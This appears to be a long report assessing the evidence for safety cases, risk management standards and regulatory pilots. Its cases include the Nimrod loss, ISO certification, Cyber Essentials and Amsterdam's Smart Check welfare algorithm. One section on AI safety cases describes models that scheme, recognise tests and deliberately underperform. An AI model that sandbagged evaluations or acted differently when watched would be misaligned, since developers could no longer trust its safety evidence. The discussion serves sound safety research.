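| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
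| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and aircraft on operations had a leak a fortnight by 2006 |

These are mostly errors about the operating setting, and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected them. The staff at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at an office of BAE Systems, the manufacturer.

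The fatal hazard was nevertheless on the list, as H73. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, reports that BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including H73, which was both. A project team at the Ministry of Defence then dealt with the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

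The safety case missed one way for fuel to reach the pipe. During refuelling, fuel could overflow through a valve just ahead of the compartment, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through the joints. Crews had already seen fuel come out of this valve. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow was the most likely source of the fuel, which would mean the leak could have happened without any part of the aircraft breaking.

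Two organisations were meant to check BAE Systems' work. The ministry's project team put a relatively junior person in charge and didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave both organisations the impression that the job was complete and deliberately didn't tell them how many hazards it had left open. A reviewer who hasn't read the report is just as likely to sign off a dangerous aircraft as a safe one, so the signature shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

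Many people also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Thirty years without this kind of fire is evidence of safety, and probably better evidence than most of what was in the safety case. But part of that record predates the permanent refuelling equipment, which was installed in about 1989, and the RAF's much heavier use of the ageing aircraft from the late 1990s. A hot-air pipe had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was being prepared.

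Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, since hazard H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to look at the compartment. But the conclusion is a judgement about what would have happened, and a single crash can't show whether the fleet would have been safer or more dangerous without a safety case. The inquiry is much stronger evidence that an approved safety case can be wrong about simple facts.

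The same problem occurs outside aviation. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod's safety case with a butcher's food-hygiene plan that promised to cool meat at a physically impossible speed. The plan also left out bought-in products, whose mishandling caused an outbreak of disease. Inspectors had missed both faults. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled similar complaints at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector had said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the accepted safety case was adequate.

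### Faults that careful readers find

Anyone who read the Nimrod reports would have seen the open hazards, but bad reasoning is harder to spot in a document that looks complete. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in published safety cases. They found eight cases and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two were preliminary arguments about European air traffic, and the third was about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay for millions of years. Two of the researchers read each case independently, then agreed which of their comments identified real fallacies.

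| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Agreed total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft with less vertical distance between them | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing all of Europe's airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The two readers found 45 fallacies in total, but only eight were found by both. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because the first safety case repeated one faulty inference 15 times. Reader B marked it every time, while Reader A stopped marking it after the first few. But each reader also found two ambiguous phrases in that document, and neither found the other's.

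A typical fault was evidence that had no bearing on the claim. One safety case gave four reasons why the training for flight crews was well designed, but three were only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The case for the whole of Europe's airspace had a more serious gap. It argued that the whole was safe because each region was safe, but did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

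Greenwell and colleagues judged only the reasoning and didn't follow up on the systems, which may have been safe even where the arguments were flawed. Three documents chosen for readability also can't show how common fallacies are in safety cases generally. The result raises more concern about the review process than about the safety of the systems. If two people trained to look for fallacies find mostly different ones, a single reviewer's failure to find any is weak evidence that an argument has none.

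### When staff write their own

After the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave wanted the people who operate a system to help write its safety case. Clinical teams in a programme for British hospitals did something similar, writing safety cases for parts of their own work, such as prescribing medicines to newly admitted patients. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) studied the programme at nine hospital sites, conducting 143 interviews and analysing the 13 safety cases the teams produced. A fourteenth was due, but one site struggled with the programme and never produced it.

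The teams were good at finding hazards. Eleven of the documents included a count of hazards, with a median of 22 and a maximum of 99. One participant had worked in the same hospital for years and was surprised to learn what colleagues actually did. Teams could fix some of the problems themselves, especially confusion about who was responsible for a task and poor communication between staff.

None of the 13 safety cases both claimed unambiguously that its part of the hospital was safe and supported that claim with a strong argument. Some sites instead listed what they had done. No site explicitly discussed whether it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, the usual test in other industries. Many of the remaining hazards came from staff shortages or computer systems that couldn't exchange information, and even the hospital's board didn't have the power to fix some of these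 hazards.

The hospital teams' safety cases look rather good compared with the Nimrod's, though they failed if the purpose of a safety case is to establish safety. One team told its board plainly that its processes were unsafe, which is roughly what BAE Systems should have told the Ministry of Defence. Incentives probably helped, because BAE Systems had a job to hand over, while the hospital teams hoped that showing the dangers would win them attention and money. The teams also had no regulator waiting for them to say their processes were safe.

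Even these documents had omissions that a reader couldn't detect. An observer noted that staff at one meeting didn't bother to write down some changes they wanted, because they knew the changes were impossible. A board that reads such a safety case learns only about the problems its staff think can be solved.

Boards also had trouble deciding what to do with the findings. They had to weigh hazards that might hurt someone against hazards that already had. One senior leader compared this to councils waiting for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing. Another worried that a safety case would make one part of the hospital perfect "while everything else is actually terrible".

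The study could not establish whether patients were safer. It had no comparison group of hospitals, and the teams received training, expert advice and tools for finding hazards along with the instruction to write a safety case. Any benefit might have come mostly from mapping the work and talking to colleagues rather than from the document itself. Some teams reported improvements, but statistical checks did not always confirm them, and Liberati and colleagues say that poor data limited what they could conclude about safety.

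### Whether offshore work became safer

The best-known regulations on safety cases followed the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, in which an explosion and fires destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case, and Britain introduced the requirement in 1992. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), published by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found a positive effect and "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk".

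Thirteen safety cases contained enough numbers to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. In these documents, the companies estimated a total of four deaths a year across the 13 installations before the work and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70 per cent. These are calculations, not counts of deaths, and the lower estimate assumes that the companies would finish the work. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. Improvements at the other ten installations would have saved a total of about one life every two years.

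The regulator says that other changes probably contributed. Companies had been altering their platforms since the disaster, and new rules had required them to fit emergency valves to pipelines. Researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had shaped their systems for managing safety. Nine named the regulations as a direct influence, and ten of the other 12 said the main influence was Cullen's report. But the regulations came from Cullen's report, and some companies had acted early because they expected them. Because there was no group of companies outside the scheme, it isn't clear that anyone could have separated these effects.

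The same researchers surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, and 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. This is encouraging for morale, but it doesn't show that the risks were being managed, since the Nimrod's managers were also confident. Almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator to the company.

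The regulator's review of the documents provides better evidence. By March 1995, its assessors had sent companies 13 notes about problems that the companies had to resolve before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Companies responded by fitting new equipment, looking harder for hazards and protecting escape routes better against fire. In these instances the assessors' notes led to physical changes, so the procedure worked at the operational level. The review of the Nimrod's safety case led to no such changes, although it was also supposed to have independent readers.

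A comparison with accident records would have been even more convincing, but in 1995 the regulations were not yet fully in force. The regulator was also assessing its own policy, though it had commissioned the surveys from outsiders, partly to encourage frank answers, and it published the companies' complaints about paperwork.

### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

The researchers estimated that complying with the offshore regulations cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Companies might have reduced more risk by spending the money on something else. This is the central point of *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety case researchers at the University of York. They call the empirical evidence for the method weak. The main investigation of whether it works relied on earlier literature and interviews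 with practitioners, and they describe reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

They don't conclude that safety cases are useless. Few safety methods have good evidence behind them, because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare and companies won't pay to do the same project twice. They would stop asking whether safety cases work and ask instead whether they are better than the alternatives, and if so, where, when and how.

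Their proposal starts with watching engineers at work to learn what problems they have. Researchers would then write down rival explanations of how a safety case changes what people do, including some in which it makes things worse, and look for evidence that favours one over another. In their example, a team justifying the software in an aircraft could write a structured argument, keep a detailed log of hazards, or follow an established software standard. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see which approach best helps engineers understand how the software could contribute to an accident. They would then count incidents caused by the software over five years of operation.

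Habli and colleagues expect the benefit of a more rigorous safety argument to depend on the system. It might add very little for the braking software of an ordinary piloted aircraft, which engineers already understand well, but it might prevent incidents with software that steers a pilotless aircraft around an airport. They admit that a full comparison would be expensive, and they think observing a single method in a real company is more feasible.

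Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 missile programs, has suggested that safety cases may do harm even if we ignore their cost. She is partly concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. Someone asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons why it is safe. The Nimrod safety case closely fits this description. The people who wrote it believed the aircraft was safe before they started, and they stopped considering fire because they thought it had a fire suppression system, which did not exist.

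Supporters of safety cases have several replies. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms for assuming that engineers write a safety case only when the design is finished, whereas good practice is to start early enough to change the design. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Two of their York colleagues, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, recommend replacing the claim that a system is safe with the claim that "the risks are controlled", and saying where more work is necessary. Kelly also warns that a safety case needs a skilled critic as well as a skilled author. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", but he called the method "invaluable".

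The change of wording seems useful but small, because a company that needs approval has the same reason to argue that its risks are controlled as to argue that its system is safe. The critic matters more, and the offshore assessors show what one can achieve. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser on paper, so an organisation has to check that its critic has read the argument and raised objections. Prescriptive rules, the usual alternative, don't avoid the problem, since someone could tick "fire suppression fitted" on a checklist without inspecting the compartment.

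### Arguments about AI models

Most safety cases published so far for advanced AI are templates or sketches. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer describes ways an attacker might use the model, turns each into test tasks, and argues from the model's poor results that it couldn't help much with a real attack. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) considers models that might secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A developer could argue, among other things, that the model isn't capable of such scheming or that its scheming couldn't do serious harm.

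Both papers set out forms of argument, and neither compares a completed safety case with what happened after a model's release. OpenAI's researchers came closer by replaying ChatGPT conversations and comparing forecasts with behaviour in real use, but they tested only one kind of evidence that a safety case might contain.

An argument from inability depends heavily on how closely the tests match an attacker's situation. An attacker may have better tools, more time and more specialist knowledge than the testers. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, so a test result that was accurate in March could be wrong by September. This resembles the claim about the Nimrod's hot-air pipe, which was supposed to be used only while the engines started.

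An argument that a model lacks an ability also depends on the model having tried its best, because a low score doesn't show inability if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly. An argument that a model behaves well by choice depends instead on the model behaving the same way outside a test. Since Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was in a test, a developer would need evidence for either assumption. Balesni and colleagues say their arguments rest on many assumptions that developers could not yet confidently satisfy.

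Some assumptions are about the company and would be much easier to check. A developer might argue that only approved customers can use a model, that staff read the alerts from its monitoring system, or that nobody will connect it to more powerful tools without a new assessment. Access records and a list of connected tools would show whether these claims still hold a month after release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that AI safety cases mostly stop at the decision to release, before anyone could make that check.

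## What risk management standards change in organisations that adopt them

A risk management standard covers how an organisation handles risk in general, whereas a safety case covers one system. Thousands of organisations may adopt the same standard, so researchers can compare adopters with similar organisations that didn't adopt it and see whether fewer people got hurt at the adopters.

### What a certificate certifies

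Most standards go through a review on paper before they are approved. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), specialists appointed by national standards bodies write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it and then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This process is good at finding clauses that some industry or country couldn't apply, but it doesn't require evidence that organisations using the draft had fewer accidents.

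An organisation can then pay an auditor to check that it follows the standard and, if it does, to issue a certificate. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on health and safety at work, points out in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA, that these certificates don't require any particular safety record. The organisation only has to operate a management system that meets the standard's requirements. A warehouse where somebody is injured every month can hold a certificate if its managers record each injury, investigate it and set targets for reducing the number. The certificate is fairly good evidence that an organisation has adopted the standard, but it doesn't show whether harm fell.

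### Injuries before and after certification

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing safety at work, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. Heras-Saizarbitoria et al. (2019) found it surprising that so few studies had checked it against accident rates. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) made this comparison for American workplaces between 1995 and 2016 in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*

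Ten certification companies gave the researchers the names, addresses and dates for just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA. The injury records came from a government survey that goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and private employers must answer it by law. The analysis covered only about 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. This is probably because the survey covers only a sample of workplaces each year.

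Certified workplaces might be safer for reasons unrelated to the standard, so Viswanathan and colleagues used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each workplace was to seek certification, given its characteristics, and paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that was about as likely to seek it. They then compared how the two groups changed over time (difference-in-differences). If the certified workplaces went from 10 injuries a year to 6 while their matches went from 10 to 7.5, the researchers would attribute only the drop from 7.5 to 6, or 20 per cent, to certification.

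Those injury counts are invented, but 20 per cent is the actual estimate for all injuries and illnesses. The estimate was 24 per cent for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

The workplaces that sought certification were already safer than comparable ones. In an earlier version of the study, each additional injury or illness was associated with 21 per cent lower odds of adopting the standard within two years, according to Cottam. Simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would have attributed this existing difference to the standard. Matching removes the differences that show up in the data, but not the effect of, say, a new safety manager who applied for the certificate and replaced the old machinery in the same year. Changes in record-keeping could also distort the result, since a workplace that wants to keep its certificate has some reason to leave minor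 injuries out of the log, while more careful recording would raise the count.

In other places, less safe firms may be more likely to apply. Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms seeking certification had higher accident rates than other firms. If a firm applies because it had an unusually bad year, its injuries will probably fall the following year even without the standard.

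The study relies on injury records rather than managers' opinions, and it is good evidence that a standard about process can reduce harm. BSI, which sells certification, says the research conclusively proved the benefit, but that claim is too strong for one matched study in one country.

The evidence for ISO 9001 is weaker, but the standard covers the quality of products and services, not safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted the standard, but total injury costs did not.

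Levine and Toffel matched adopters with other companies on past injuries, payroll, staff numbers, sales, how dangerous the jobs were and other factors, but some differences remained. Their online appendix shows that before adoption, injury costs had risen by roughly 25 per cent on average at the adopters and fallen by about 4 per cent at their matches. If the rise was bad luck, injuries would have come down anyway, and the slight improvement overstates the standard's effect. The difference could itself be chance, because it was the only one of 21 such checks that was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

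The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. In one model, their risk of closing was about a twentieth of their matches' risk, a difference that is hard to attribute to a quality standard. The two groups had similar credit ratings, so the adopters weren't obviously in better financial health. But a company that expects to close has little reason to seek certification, and a company about to win a big customer may need it for the contract. Matching can't account for these expectations, which could also affect a study of injuries.

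### Cyber Essentials on paper and in insurance claims

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme has both a desk study of its controls and later data on the organisations that use them. The scheme began in 2014 and certifies that an organisation has five basic defences: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, malware protection, and prompt security updates.

Government security specialists investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of the five Cyber Essentials controls would have stopped them, according to Anne W's article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. The controls were bound to do well on those attacks because the specialists chose them after studying the attacks.

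The desk study was a fairer test. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues randomly selected 200 known vulnerabilities from public lists for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that were unsuitable. They judged on paper whether the five controls would protect a small or medium-sized firm from an attacker using each one. A later study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, looked at 20 firms and 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of them. Its results appear in the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from DSIT, the government department responsible for technology.

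| Desk study | Vulnerabilities | Controls stop the attack | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 200 | 65.5% | 30.5% | 4% |
| 2019 | 137 | 69% | 29% | 1.5% |

People usually quote a different figure, that the controls stop 99 per cent of vulnerabilities. It comes from the 2015 study's analysis of four firms' networks and counts partial protection as protection. In almost all the partial cases, the firm would be exposed until the software's maker released a fix. DSIT repeats the figure without this qualification.

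The desk study also assumed that firms apply the controls. One of the four, a finance company with about 20 staff, didn't strictly enforce its own rule against using extra devices, such as smartphones, to go online, and had never updated the software in its network equipment. A certificate might not reveal habits like these. At the basic level, a firm assesses itself, a board member signs the answers and an outside assessor reviews them. Fewer than a third of the organisations certified in the year to February 2024 also held the higher level, which includes independent testing.

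The figures from real use look even better than the desk study's. Certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to an NCSC review that DSIT cites. Anne W later said they were 92 per cent less likely to claim. Her figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification, and she doesn't explain how it made the comparison.

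Both kinds of evidence suggest that the controls help, but the percentages measure different things. The 2015 desk study excluded dishonest employees, targeted attacks and social engineering, such as phishing. If half of all claims began in one of these ways and the controls prevented none of them, claims could fall by at most 50 per cent. A 92 per cent fall would then require the controls to work well against the excluded threats too, or certified firms to be safer for other reasons.

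Selection alone could produce a gap of about the reported size. For example, careful firms might make a claim 1 per cent of the time and careless firms 5 per cent, whether or not they are certified. If every certified firm is careful and nine in ten uncertified firms are careless, certified firms will make 78 per cent fewer claims. A firm that got its insurance free with a certificate may also be more likely to forget that it can claim.

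One case partly avoids this problem because the firms didn't volunteer. A large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get the higher certificate, and the NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80 per cent. But there was no comparison group, and a company worried enough to make that request may also have tightened its security in other ways.

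For its own evaluation, DSIT surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, in order to compare the two groups. But it didn't match the groups in detail, and it didn't measure attacks, which can be rare and which firms are reluctant to disclose. Among the certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls had improved their protection. They also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the certificate.

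Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security as those that had been. DSIT attributes this to overconfidence among the uncertified, citing interviews in which certificate holders described weaknesses they found while preparing for certification. The survey answers are equally consistent with certification making little difference, or with both groups being overconfident.

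Neither the desk study nor the insurance figures yet show how much safer certification makes a firm. An insurer could estimate this better by tracking firms before and after certification and comparing them with uncertified firms of similar size, industry and claims history.

### Standards for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify organisations against it. An older standard of the same type, ISO 27001, covers information security. In DSIT's survey, 42 per cent of the 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. A company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 could similarly lack specific controls, such as a reliable way to switch off its chatbot.

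The injury study is a good model for measuring the effects of ISO/IEC 42001, but it would be hard to copy. Researchers would need to count harm at certified and uncertified organisations for several years before and after certification, and the standard is only three years old. Harm from AI systems can also be harder to count than injuries at work, because a loan applicant, for example, may never find out that an AI system wrongly contributed to their refusal.

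The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has the same difficulty, which NIST left to future work. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) looked for places where the framework might fail inside a company by having a language model, GPT-5.5, play employees of a consumer lender who were using it to deal with a problem.

The model played four roles: a senior executive of the whole company, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and the person responsible for the AI system. The system was either a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan or a "copilot", a language model that helps staff assess applications. In the first of three problems, the lender had decided a borderline case against an applicant and given a weak justification. In the second, lending patterns seemed to disadvantage a legally protected group, and nobody knew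 why or who was accountable. In the third, staff had drifted from the intended way of working and relied too heavily on the system.

GPT-5.5 answered each of the 24 combinations five times, and a language model scored the 120 answers against fixed criteria. All 120 got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable work and saying who was responsible for what. Scores varied on whether that work would achieve anything.

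| Full marks for | Credit-risk model | Lending copilot |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fitting the system as people use it | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value: the company could better notice, decide on or correct problems | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction: a specific way in which harm would become less likely or less severe | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The credit-risk model produces scores that the lender can check, set thresholds for and test for bias. Much of the copilot's risk lies in how staff read its suggestions and write up their decisions, so it is less clear what the lender should monitor or correct. When staff relied on the copilot too heavily, the framework fitted the situation fully in 16 of 20 answers, but none got full marks for reducing risk.

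Results also varied by role. All 30 of the senior executive's answers got full marks for governance value, compared with 18 for the business-line executive, 6 for the middle manager and 3 for the person responsible for the system. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the differences to authority rather than better reasoning. The people closest to the system may notice a problem first, but they often can't pause it or pay for a correction.

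This is a plausible diagnosis, and the electricity retailer's call-centre staff are in the same position. But the study is itself a desk test, with imaginary staff at an imaginary lender. Simons and Broniatowski say its purpose is "not to predict how real organizational actors would behave". The small p-values they report are for one language model's scored answers, not for lenders.

The scoring rules also partly explain some of the results. To score well, an answer needed a strong connection to someone with authority, which favours roles that already have authority. Every answer that got full marks for risk reduction also got them for governance value, but the criteria define risk reduction as something that value-adding governance achieves. The gap between the credit-risk model and the copilot is more informative because the rules didn't require it, although the scorer knew which system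 each answer was about.

Simons and Broniatowski call the test conservative because the framework often failed to produce governance value even though the simulated employees knew unusually well who could decide what. But real employees have other advantages. A middle manager can call an executive, argue for a decision and try again next week, whereas the simulated one was limited to a single written answer.

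A real lender could test the diagnosis with its own records. It could list every concern that the people running its AI systems raised last year, then count how many reached someone who could act and how many led to a change in the system or in how staff used it.

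## Regulatory pilots and the first years of enforcement

Unlike the electricity retailer, the city of Amsterdam ran a pilot. Its Smart Check algorithm was meant to flag welfare applications for investigators to examine more closely. The city consulted widely, tested the model for bias and corrected the bias it found. It then tried the model on real applicants, and the results differed from those in the earlier tests.

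### Smart Check on paper

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send a suspicious application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

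The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application using 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and any previous benefits, and flagged those above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it calculated the scores.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory group of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 the council still called for the experiment to end, arguing that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent were fraudulent.

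To test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained figures for the first version of the model that show how much depends on this choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

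The first measure suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the second suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

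The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among those who had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

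The city reported these results in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, saying that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains both claims, although it lists the algorithm as out of use.

### The live pilot

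In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. A flag still didn't automatically lead to rejection. One employee checked whether the application was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

The model flagged more people than the old process had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had changed direction:

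| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model on paper | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Roughly equal | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men | Men | Women, by 22 per cent |

Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for this.

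The pilot's 22 per cent gap between women and men in wrongful flags could be partly chance, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10 per cent) and 98 women, a rate about 22 per cent higher. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the same percentage gap would appear by chance only about one time in thirty.

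Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed each one in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, the comparison with caseworkers relies on their earlier performance, and the 2023 applicants may have differed from the people they screened then.

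In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the correction did not carry over

This was partly because the model was trained on data from an unusual group of people. Caseworkers had already found most of them suspicious, and more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation. In ordinary operation, the city flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

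The share of a model's flags that are correct depends on how many applications deserve investigation. Consider a hypothetical model that catches 70 per cent of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, it flags 475, and 74 per cent of those flags are correct. If only 7 per cent deserve investigation, the same model flags about 282, and only 17 per cent of those flags are correct.

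Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low for real applicants and could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the choice of threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

The correction may have been too strong. Reweighting gives the past errors of Western applicants more weight than they had in the records. If some of the original bias existed only in the older applications, a correction large enough to remove it there would overcorrect on new ones. The team had also corrected only for nationality and judged the result by one measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports found that the same reweighting widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

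The outcome was partly subjective, as the city admitted, because staff decided whether an application had deserved investigation. The bias in the pilot was in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias. This may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that different people were judging the applications, or judging them differently.

Another round of tests on the old applications would probably not have found these problems. The city could have tested the corrected model on a fresh set of recent applications, again with no consequences for the applicants. This would have taken some of the experts' time.

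### A failed model and a useful pilot

Critics can reasonably call Smart Check a failure of the whole approach. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, said it had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The model passed official review and did well on the bias test, but it did badly with real applicants. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

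Smart Check's defenders can point out that the city found the fault within months and stopped the pilot. The city's criteria were that the model should treat applicants without bias and detect problems better than caseworkers, and it did neither. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had no such check, and the resulting scandal involved nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused over six years. The Smart Check pilot showed that its model didn't work after 1,600 applications and half a million euros, which is little by comparison.

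The first reading seems right about the tests before the pilot, and the second about the pilot itself. But some of the team wanted another 12 months to refine the model, and a less cautious politician than Groot Wassink might have agreed instead of stopping. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias".

The pilot prevented a bad model from causing more harm, but stopping didn't make the welfare system fairer. The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

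Amsterdam is only one case, and an unusually open one. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that few systems built on responsible-AI principles have faced independent journalistic scrutiny. The evidence leaves out cities that skip the pilot or keep its results private.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 came into force in July 2023 without a field trial. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year, an independent auditor must test the tool for race and gender bias. The employer must post the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city held two rounds of public comment on the rules and delayed the law twice, so its text had plenty of review.

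Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied compliance a few months after the law took effect. They asked 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both. The researchers drew many of the employers from those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. They also included employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the share with audits.

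The low numbers don't prove that employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Suppose two shops buy the same software for scoring applicants. The law covers the shop that interviews the ten highest scorers, but not the one that gives the score the same weight as an interview. Each shop decides for itself whether it is covered, and an outsider can't see how it uses the score.

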